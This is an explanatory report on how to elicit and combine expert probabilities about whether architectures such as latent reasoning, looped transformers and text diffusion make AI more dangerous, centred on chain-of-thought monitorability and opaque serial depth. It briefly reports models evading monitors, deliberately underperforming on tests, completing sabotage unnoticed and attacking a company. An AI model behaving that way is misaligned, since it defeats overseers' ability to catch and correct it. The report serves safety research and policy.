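# Eliciting and combining expert probabilities about which AI architectures are more dangerous

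## What is a model architecture, and why might one be more dangerous than another?

AI risk researchers often think that some ways of building a model are more dangerous than others. Their most debated claim concerns how a language model does its long reasoning. Most current models reason by writing text, which people and other programs can read. Another design lets a model reason in long lists of numbers that never become text, and many safety researchers think this is riskier. Judgements like this usually begin as intuitions. If experts state them as probabilities, other people can compare them, combine them, and sometimes check them against what later happens.

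### Credence and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.7 that her company's next model will beat the last one on some test. Roughly speaking, she would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the new model scores higher.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A single forecast is almost no evidence of calibration, because 0.7 may have been a reasonable probability even if the new model fails the test. If the engineer makes twenty forecasts at 0.7 and about fourteen come true, she is well calibrated. If only ten do, she is overconfident, and her colleagues should treat her next 0.7 as closer to 0.5. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that half of all new models beat their predecessors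 can answer 0.5 every time and be calibrated, but those forecasts won't help anyone tell which models are more likely to do so.

### What belongs to the architecture

An architecture is the structure of a model's computation: what the model computes, in what order, and what it passes from one step to the next. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside that structure. Developers can train the same architecture to imitate text from the web, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for outcomes such as a correct proof or a program that runs.

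Engineers call the ordinary software around a trained model the harness. Raschka, who writes about language-model design, describes an agent that operates a computer. Its harness sends the model a screenshot, the model predicts a click or a key press, and the harness carries out that action and sends back a new screenshot. A paradigm is broader than any of these parts, because it is a way of building AI that includes both the architecture and the main training method. One example is a transformer trained on text and then by reinforcement learning on its written reasoning.

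These distinctions matter when something goes wrong and people want to know why. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. A few days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was less likely to write down incriminating information as it reasoned and better at controlling what it wrote. The document did not attribute this to the architecture. Raschka suspects that more capable models simply need fewer written steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers the public evidence consistent with a large contribution from architectural change. Nobody outside the company can settle this, because training and architecture changed together.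 An expert who calls an architecture dangerous therefore has to decide whether to assume everything else stays fixed or to include the training and harness that would probably come with it.

### The main designs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention draws in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each pass through the layers allows only a limited amount of computation, so for hard problems the model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and uses them as input for later passes.

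*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow that written channel is. Results from lower layers stay available to higher layers at later tokens, but they can never go back down for more processing. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer, and it carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that is 16 bits, while the state at the top layer contains thousands of numbers. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, and a model under this constraint is a text-reasoning model.

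A mixture of experts replaces part of each layer with many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. Developers can then add weights without adding much computation per token. This doesn't change how the model's reasoning passes through written text.

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts, with a running summary of fixed size that the model updates at every token. DeltaNets also keep a summary, but update it with a rule that corrects what it already contains. Developers usually mix these recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that the designers of one hybrid, Kimi Linear, found three recurrent layers to each attention layer best at a fixed computing budget. Although the hidden summary passes from token to token,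 Redwood Research argues that it mostly isn't hidden reasoning, because a computer could obtain the same result from the tokens alone with a moderate number of extra steps. The group still finds the added depth in one large DeltaNet model, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning.

Looped transformers, also known as recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times before producing each token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that passes every token through its 22 layers twice and so gets 44 layers' worth of computation from 22 layers' worth of weights. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does far more looping. It has eight layers and runs the middle four 32 times, for an effective depth of 132. Looped models can still write a chain of thought, but they do more unseen computation before each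 word of it. Whether that matters depends heavily on the number of loops, because a short stack of layers run twice resembles an ordinary model with more layers.

Latent recurrence removes the bottleneck. The best-known example is COCONUT, built at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). When COCONUT reasons, it feeds the state from its top layer back in at the bottom without turning it into a word first. The researchers started with written reasoning examples and replaced the written steps with these "continuous thoughts" in stages. On GPT-2, a small and old model, this method beat written reasoning on a logic puzzle that requires search, apparently because one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer feeds back both the chosen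 token and the hidden state. It produces ordinary text while a second, numerical channel runs alongside, so readable text does not prove that the reasoning went through it. Both designs let a model carry out long reasoning in internal states without writing it down. This is called latent reasoning, and forecasters often call it "neuralese".

Text diffusion models start from blanks or noise, draft a whole passage at once, and revise it over repeated steps. In some, including LLaDA and Dream, only tokens carry over from one step to the next. In Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, hidden states carry over too, and Redwood Research groups it with the much less readable designs. Redwood expects even the token-only models' intermediate drafts to be harder to follow than a chain of thought, because they are likely to look garbled.

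Some models update their own weights while in use, a technique called test-time training. As the model works through a task, it takes small training steps that store what it has read in its weights. In the variants that worry Redwood Research most, developers also train the model in advance to make those updates useful, so it learns to store useful information in a form nobody can read.

"Brain-like" reinforcement-learning agents are the vaguest entry, and they are a different paradigm as well as a different architecture. No one has yet built one with the general ability of a large language model. The proposed agent would learn continuously from experience, build a model of its surroundings, score possible plans with a learned estimate of future reward, and act on the highest-scoring plan. Its built-in rewards would play the role that hunger or curiosity plays in an animal. It could use language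 but would have no particular need to think in it.

### How architecture could affect danger

The best-documented way an architecture can be more dangerous is by making a model's reasoning harder to read. A developer who can read the reasoning may catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, and investigators can work out afterwards why the model acted as it did. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that reading chains of thought helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model. After OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the chains of thought were among the few means of reconstructing events, according to a policy researcher cited in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026). A latent-reasoning model would leave far less to read. Safety researchers measure how much reasoning could be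 hidden by using opaque serial depth, the longest run of computing steps a system can perform without passing through something readable.

Readable text offers limited protection, however, because a chain of thought can omit the real reason for an answer. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed, even though it wrote its reasoning in text. Hidden states are not completely unreadable, though. Google DeepMind researchers report that they can often tell what DiffusionGemma's hidden states encode. Redwood Research doubts that methods for interpreting hidden states can replace a readable chain of thought, and predicts that they will work less well on larger models. Most of the evidence favours readable text over hidden states, but how much danger the difference adds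 is a matter of judgement.

Memory and communication raise a similar problem on a longer timescale. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) study that draws on interviews with 25 experts, notes that current systems store their memories and send messages to one another in text. Future systems might store vectors instead, or keep changing their weights between sessions. An agent could then reason in clear English during one session and still carry something unreadable into the next. If its weights also change, the model in use will differ somewhat from the one the developer tested. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists messages between agents as a separate place for overseers to look, alongside chains of thought, external actions and internal activations.

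Goal-directedness is harder to attribute to architecture. A system is goal-directed to the extent that it picks actions for their expected effect on some objective and keeps finding new means when the first ones fail. This makes a mistaken objective more dangerous, because the system looks for ways around obstacles, including human supervisors. A brain-like agent would have goal-directedness built in, through a component dedicated to scoring plans. But reinforcement learning on long tasks can produce persistent, goal-seeking behaviour in an ordinary transformer, which has no such component in its design. Training may well matter more here than architecture, and an expert who fears brain-like agents may actually be worried about the training.

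Finally, an architecture could be more dangerous because it raises capability quickly. If each model is slightly stronger than the one before, last year's tests and safeguards remain roughly adequate, but a large jump could overtake them. The measured gains from latent feedback and looping are useful but much smaller than that. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of equal size and found that feeding the top state back in saved at most 48% of the training computation. When size was allowed to vary, an ordinary transformer about 1.2 times larger did slightly better with the same training computation, though it took more computation to run. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter model roughly matched ordinary models trained on one and a half times as much text. For looping, Raschka cites an estimated saving of 6.8% to 18%.

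These experiments are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and results from small experiments have not always held at larger scale. In one study of looping that Raschka describes, the ordinary transformer did better than the looped one at the smallest size but often did worse at larger sizes. Huang and colleagues' fitted law also predicts that the savings will keep growing with more data. The results so far are therefore only weak evidence against a sudden jump from latent reasoning.

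An architecture can increase danger through one of these routes and not through the others. Using a mixture of experts barely affects readability, while a latent-reasoning model might be much harder to read but no more goal-directed than an otherwise identical model that reasons in text. So two people who both call an architecture "more dangerous" may have quite different mechanisms in mind.

### Why the choice comes early

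A laboratory has to settle most of an architecture before its main training run, because weights learned in one structure do not transfer directly to another. Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary model that had already been trained. The laboratory then plans its software and hardware around the architecture, and changing it later can mean repeating much of the training.

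The usual argument holds less well for latent feedback than for most changes, because the feedback is technically easy to add or remove. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary method for about the first three quarters of training and only then introduced the feedback, so a laboratory could start from a standard, partly trained model and decide late. Their model can also run with the feedback switched off, with some loss of performance.

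Commercial pressure may make a move to latent reasoning much harder to undo. Turing Post's *What if AI stops thinking in words?*, from July 2026, describes written reasoning as slow and expensive, and identifies four research groups working on the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning to latent reasoning, which had been the main obstacle to it. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its technique, after which a company that went back to readable text would give up an advantage its competitors kept.

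Outsiders had little chance to comment on Astra before its release, because the report of its design appeared only about two days earlier and OpenAI had published no full description. OpenAI's researchers did tell critics that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well others could monitor their models. Redwood Research notes that anyone with the plans for a model can work out its opaque depth before training begins. At that stage there is no trained model to test, so a decision about danger has to rest largely on what experts expect.

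## How can "more dangerous" be turned into a question with a probability for an answer?

An expert can put a probability only on a claim that could turn out true or false. "Latent reasoning is more dangerous than reasoning in text" is too vague for that. One expert may read it as a claim about human extinction this century, and another as one about sabotage inside an AI company next year. If they answer 2% and 40%, they may still agree on how likely each event is.

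### What the question has to fix

The question needs to define the harm by a threshold that anyone could check, such as "at least 10,000 deaths" rather than "catastrophe". It also needs to specify the cause, because hidden reasoning may affect the risk of an AI system defying its developer differently from the risk of a criminal misusing an obedient one. Finally, it needs an end date, because an architecture that slowly weakens oversight could look harmless over two years but account for much of the risk over twenty.

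The names of the architectures also need clear definitions. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant uses "neuralese" for two things. The first is written reasoning that has drifted into something people can't follow, which can happen to an ordinary transformer under heavy training. The second is latent reasoning built into the architecture. A forecaster who gives 60% to "neuralese by 2030" might mean either.

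Another participant would judge models by test results instead of design. Companies would use a model internally only if it failed to complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers had done their best to draw the ability out. This measures the danger more directly. But researchers can run the test only on a trained model, and by then the company has strong reasons to dispute a bad result. The test also covers only the misbehaviour they thought to look for. A forecast meant to inform the choice of architecture needs a definition that people can apply before training.

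The hardest decision is what to hold equal between the two architectures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning. In practice, all else can't be equal. If both models get the same training computation, the latent-reasoning one will probably be more capable, judging by small experiments by Huang and colleagues, and part of its extra danger will come from that capability. If the models are instead matched on capability test scores, the comparison better isolates the effect of unreadable reasoning, but it leaves out the capability gain that is one of the main reasons a company would choose latent reasoning.

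The question also has to specify whether deployment is held fixed and which year it covers, though no single choice is correct. A company that can't read its model's reasoning might keep the model away from sensitive systems, and holding deployment fixed leaves the effect of that precaution out of the answer. The year matters because methods for interpreting hidden states may improve, so a latent-reasoning model could be easier to inspect in 2035 than in 2027.

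### The chance of adoption and the chance of harm

"How likely is it that latent reasoning leads to a disaster?" combines two questions. Companies have to adopt it, and then the harm has to follow:

P(adoption and harm) = P(adoption) × P(harm | adoption)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose one expert gives adoption 20% and harm after adoption 30%, while another gives 60% and 10%. Both put the probability of adoption followed by harm at 6%, but the first thinks latent reasoning is less likely to be adopted and more dangerous if it is. Different evidence would also change their minds. For example, a prediction market on whether companies will adopt the design is relevant only to the probability of adoption.

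"Adoption" could mean one experimental model or every leading product. A forecaster could borrow the boundary in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which covers every general-purpose model inside a company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier.

### "If companies adopt it" and "if we made them adopt it"

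Even a precise conditional question can mislead someone who has to choose an architecture, because companies' adoption of latent reasoning would also be evidence about the conditions they faced. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a think-tank paper, points to competition, since a developer that would rather keep readable text might give it up for fear of being outcompeted. Fierce competition could also cause harm in other ways, such as by shortening safety testing.

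Suppose an expert thinks that a race between companies and a calmer world are equally likely, and holds these credences:

| | Race | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt latent reasoning | 80% | 20% |
| Harm if models reason in hidden states | 30% | 10% |
| Harm if models reason in text | 25% | 5% |

Imagine 100 such worlds, 50 of each kind. Companies adopt latent reasoning in 40 of the race worlds and 10 of the calm ones, so 80% of the latent-reasoning worlds are race worlds. Among the worlds that keep to text, only 20% are. The conditional credences are therefore:

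P(harm | latent) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

P(harm | text) = 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%

That is a gap of 17 points, yet within either kind of world the architecture adds only 5. To find its own effect, the expert has to imagine setting the architecture from outside while the mix of race and calm stays at half and half. Researchers in causal inference write this as "do":

P(harm | do(latent)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

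P(harm | do(text)) = 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%

The other 12 points come from the race, so a government that relied on the conditional credences could greatly overestimate the benefit of a ban. Without a ban, the overall chance of harm is 17.5%, the average of 26% and 9%. The government would expect a ban to lower it to 9%, but if the ban changed only the architecture, the chance would fall to 15%.

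The calculation assumes that the architecture doesn't affect the race, which may be false. A company that adopts a cheaper design puts pressure on its rivals, and in that case the design would cause some of the 12 points. A ban might also require an agreement that made the race less intense in other ways.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. The Frontier Model Forum recommends staying with written reasoning until methods for interpreting hidden states give similar insight. If companies followed that advice, their adoption of latent reasoning would be a sign that those methods worked, and the conditional credence could make latent reasoning look safer than it is.

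An interviewer can elicit the causal probability by asking separately about worlds where developers are racing and worlds where they aren't, or by giving the expert a reason for the choice of architecture that is unrelated to competition, such as a surprising technical result that makes latent reasoning unworkable. If one expert answers the conditional question and another the causal one, the average of their answers is not a valid estimate for either question.

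### Measuring opaque serial depth

A forecasting question also needs a boundary between text reasoning and latent reasoning that outsiders can apply. Counting layers doesn't provide one, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure based on circuits instead.

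The first step is to break a network into a circuit of very simple operations, called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so a sum of n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. The circuit adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals, and so on.

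Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes 2 steps: 1 to multiply the input by a weight and 1 to apply a simple function. Each unit in the second layer takes 4 steps: 1 to multiply four numbers by weights, 2 to add them, and 1 to apply the function. The output takes 3 steps: 1 to multiply and 2 to add. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

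Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the formal definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [max over paths P in C of length(P)]

The circuit's size must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a huge lookup table could replace long reasoning. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the published figures are upper bounds of this kind.

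The last step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next, so a transformer that writes a thousand words of reasoning has roughly the opaque serial depth of a single pass through its layers. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, the bound is 4,490. The 27B version has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high, at 11,662.

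Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes seconds to estimate a model's depth, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. The program estimated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably reduce depth, but the comparison is weak evidence because their mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers (28, against Gemma's 48).

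### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Everything in this measure depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user's judgement. They suggest checking whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at that point, or asking whether training pushed the model to imitate human text there. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second idea into a rule. A point counts as readable if:

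- pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images;
- developers have not added new kinds of output since;
- developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data;
- training does not send gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights, back through that point.

They call the resulting measure NLS depth, and for a standard transformer it is roughly:

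NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vector that represents each token, T is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean "round up". For a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text would add only 60 steps, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth. If the same model worked through 1,000 continuous thoughts, as COCONUT does, the depth would exceed 5 million.

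The two definitions give different numbers for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates and optimise the circuit further, and get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. They therefore recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both depths calculated by the same method.

They sort designs into three groups by whether the design leaves depth about the same, raises it moderately or raises it substantially. The table compares their grouping with the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived, leaving out constant factors. K is the number of continuous thoughts.

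| Design | Growth, per Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Increase, per Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | L(log T + log d) | None (the baseline) |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | Same as one pass | None |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) log d | Moderate for Mamba and DeltaNets |
| Continuous thoughts | L × K(log T + log d) | Substantial |
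| Unreadable long-term memory | No limit from L, T or d | Substantial |

Looped transformers belong in the middle group when they have few loops, and their depth rises in proportion to the number of loops. The two teams disagree about models that feed a weighted mixture of several possible tokens into the next step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixture as readable. Under the stricter rule, the mixture is a new kind of output, and depth rises with every step of reasoning.

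The most useful finding for forecasters may be that depth grows slowly in ordinary models. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues expect continued scaling to multiply depth by about 1.22 a year. At that rate a tenfold increase would take more than eleven years, whereas switching to continuous thoughts could increase depth by more than that at once. A threshold of ten times the depth of today's deepest open model would therefore separate the two kinds of model fairly well. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the threshold would still group Astra with models that reason in text, because OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

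Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks unusually deep because every layer repeats a small normalisation routine many times. The routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so dangerous thinking can't be hidden in it. A garbled chain of thought causes the opposite error, because it still counts as readable. They accepted this error so that the measure could be calculated before training.

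NLS depth also fails to capture how models communicate with each other. It would barely change if deeply recurrent models switched from exchanging text to exchanging hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

### DiffusionGemma: one model, two depths

DiffusionGemma shows how much a model's depth figure can depend on which points are treated as readable. It works on each block of 256 tokens for up to 48 steps, passing hidden vectors as well as the draft from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4, the text-reasoning model from which Google DeepMind adapted it. If the information passed between steps is treated as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If it is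 treated as readable, the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers reduced each vector to the few tokens it most strongly favoured. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% left the model's test scores unchanged, so the rest of each vector was mostly unnecessary. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4 on tests of how much a model's output reveals about its behaviour.

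This is good evidence about one model but weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards those that stand for ordinary words, and a future model's design might not. The monitoring tests also spanned many blocks of text, which the model writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes words.

Some reasoning within a block did disappear. In one exercise, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text no longer contained that digit.

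Experts asked only whether DiffusionGemma has "high opaque serial depth" could therefore give opposite answers. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the model counts as deep regardless of what interpretability researchers discover, while Engels and colleagues can justify the lower figure with experiments on the finished model. Whoever writes the question also has to specify maximum or typical depth, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the higher figure by about two-thirds.

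### Testing models without a chain of thought

Depth limits how much hidden reasoning a model could do, but a model may not have learned to use all of that capacity. Researchers can test how well a model reasons this way by making it answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, did this with easy maths problems and reported the result as a time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. Greenblatt had an AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, estimate how long a typical entrant in a US school maths competition would need for each problem, so the accuracy of the horizon depends on those estimates.

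Horizons are easy to misread because they depend on the tasks and the required success rate. METR estimated that Opus 4.5, when allowed to reason in writing, has a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate on METR's own tasks, which are mainly in software. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* puts the horizon at 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. A fair comparison of horizons with and without a chain of thought would need the same tasks and the same success rate. Comparing METR's figure with one from competition maths may meet neither condition.

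Small changes to the prompt can also affect how well a model reasons without writing. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt also contained meaningless filler such as a string of numbers. Filler gives a transformer more room for parallel work but adds almost nothing to its serial depth. So a model can get better at reasoning without writing while its serial depth stays nearly the same.

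Sheffield and colleagues prefer depth for high-stakes decisions partly because nobody can know a model's unwritten abilities before training it. They also see no standard way to draw those abilities out. With too little preparation, the model may not try or may deliberately underperform, while too much may teach it new skills.

Redwood Research suggests using such tests to check whether a new design improves what a model can do without writing out its reasoning by more than its overall improvement would predict. That would help separate the effect of the design from general progress. However, a participant in the neuralese discussion warns that a new architecture might at first change only the rate of improvement. Evaluators might then need several generations of models to notice the change.

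### A question with its terms filled in

A forecaster could combine these definitions in a question like this:

> Suppose that at the end of 2030 the most widely used general-purpose AI model has a maximum NLS depth at least ten times that of the deepest open model of 2026. What is the probability that, from 2031 to 2035, AI systems acting against their developers' instructions cause at least 10,000 deaths?

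A companion question would replace "at least ten times" with "at most twice". Models between two and ten times as deep, which could include some looped transformers, would need a separate question. The answers are conditional credences, so they include the effects of competition and anything else that tends to come with adoption. For the causal version, the expert would imagine two cases with the same companies, rivalry, deployment, safeguards and scores on capability tests, and change only the depth of the model.

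Someone also has to find out whether the condition holds. Companies generally keep the architectures of their best models secret, so without an independent check the answer would depend on what the company says. Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify depth figures, if necessary by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false statements.

Depth, even when verified, bears on only one of the ways a model could be dangerous. Two equally deep models can have different goals, and one may write down a bad plan that the other would conceal. No one has measured how the chance of harm changes with depth, so an expert who learns that a model is a thousand times deeper than its predecessor still has to judge whether that adds one percentage point to the risk or twenty.

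## What have experts said about the danger of particular architectures?

Experts have said a lot about which architectures worry them, but they have seldom given probabilities. They have mostly published arguments, along with some verbal ratings such as "severe" or "somewhat concerning". The few numbers come mostly from individual researchers commenting on online forums.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ratings

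The most systematic attempt is the UK AISI report by Taylor and colleagues from May 2026. They interviewed 25 people from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and combined the interviews with published research and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty "degradation pathways", or ways in which today's methods of auditing and monitoring AI could stop working, and rated pathways for likelihood and severity.

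The team rated likelihood on a scale borrowed from British intelligence analysts, in which each term stands for a range of percentages. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and the top rating means a pathway would substantially compromise one channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. If the team calls a pathway "likely", they see a 55–75% chance that it will reach its listed severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. They did not intend the ratings to cover the far more capable systems that might come later.

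A likelihood on this scale is a coarse probability of losing oversight. Whether that loss leads to harm depends on what the models do without oversight. The scale also combines the chance of adoption with the chance of damage after adoption, so two experts could both answer "likely" for different reasons.

The ratings are also the team's own judgements. They were informed by the interviews, but a single rating can't show how much 25 people disagreed, and UK AISI lists whether latent reasoning will become dominant among the experts' main disputes. It is firmer about the consequences, predicting that architectures with hidden reasoning "would severely weaken current monitoring if they emerged". In a summary of the report, Taylor says more mildly that two other features, memories stored as vectors and weights that keep changing after release, "could undermine oversight". Both judgements are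 verbal, and "could" is a very weak claim.

The experts also disagreed about whether developers can prevent harm by monitoring only a model's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. Someone who trusts these safeguards will think that hidden reasoning adds little danger, because a bad plan still has to end in an action. Two experts could therefore agree about how a model works internally and still give very different probabilities that latent reasoning leads to harm. Taylor's summary describes action monitoring as a baseline that works when the harmful action is obvious but is insufficient on its own.

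### Advice to keep reasoning in text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories, makes the best-known argument for written reasoning. They point out that language models already process and act through human language, which gives some hope of understanding them better than other kinds of AI. How far to trust the text depends on how it was produced. When a user prompts an ordinary model to explain its steps, the explanation is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. But developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text before acting, so the text can become part of the computation.

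The case for safety depends on that last point, because if it holds, a plan that takes long reasoning should leave traces in the text. With latent reasoning, there is no longer that reason to expect traces. The paper argues from this mechanism and doesn't estimate the probability of disaster under either design.

The Frontier Model Forum applied this argument in January 2026, when it recommended architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. It says both transformers and mixtures of experts meet that standard. But it calls it only "plausible" that monitoring depends on the architecture's need to reason in text. It also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and that reading the chain of thought will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning.

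The Forum's example of a good decision is a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Few people would object to that. It is harder to decide whether to accept a moderate loss of legibility for a large gain in capability, and the brief gives no way to weigh the two. A probability of harm for each design would help developers do so.

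Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make a stronger claim about the order in which things fail. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions:

- the written reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex problems;
- people can read it;
- it matches the computation the model actually performed;
- the monitor catches harmful behaviour expressed in it;
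- reading it adds something to watching the model's actions.

Latent reasoning breaks the first condition, and in their view the other four then fail too, at least until some other method gives similar insight. They scored 21 possible indicators of monitorability on how informative and practical each would be for companies to report, but they did not score the danger of the architectures.

### The alarm over GPT-6 Astra

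Reports of Astra's looped design in September 2026 drew experts' strongest warnings so far. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, said the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, called the loss of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", as Mills reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the reports were true, OpenAI would be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless".

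These statements are hard to convert into probabilities. Calling an event "the worst development to date" ranks it against earlier ones, but the increase in risk could be half a percentage point or twenty. Much of the alarm also depended on facts that weren't available at the time. OpenAI disputed the report about Astra's technique, and its chief scientist then said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. One researcher's rough calculation suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to get past monitors on one benchmark. Extra loops may not have the same effect as extra layers, but by that estimate, doubling the depth would increase this ability only modestly.

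The remaining worry is that developers of later models may be able to raise the number of loops after training, much more cheaply than they could add layers. Geiping and colleagues' looped model could use 64 loops in operation, although it had rarely run that many in training. A company could therefore release a model that runs few loops and increase the number when a competitor pulled ahead.

Some researchers who have worked with that model are more hopeful. Because it can stop after different numbers of loops, its intermediate states have to be close to something it could output, and the researchers could decode them into tokens. One of them expects looped models to be easier to interpret than ordinary models of the same depth. He still considers decoding these states much worse than reading a chain of thought, since it reveals one token at a time instead of a connected passage of reasoning.

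### Byrnes's case against brain-like agents

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain-like reinforcement-learning agents described earlier would be more dangerous than language models. He also expects something like those agents, rather than language models, to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything.

Part of Byrnes's case is that progress could be very fast. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that a brain-like system would do little of interest until its developers had built nearly all of that core. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario, which puts the comparable gap at millions of person-years. If he is right, developers would have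 very little time to test weaker versions or learn from small accidents.

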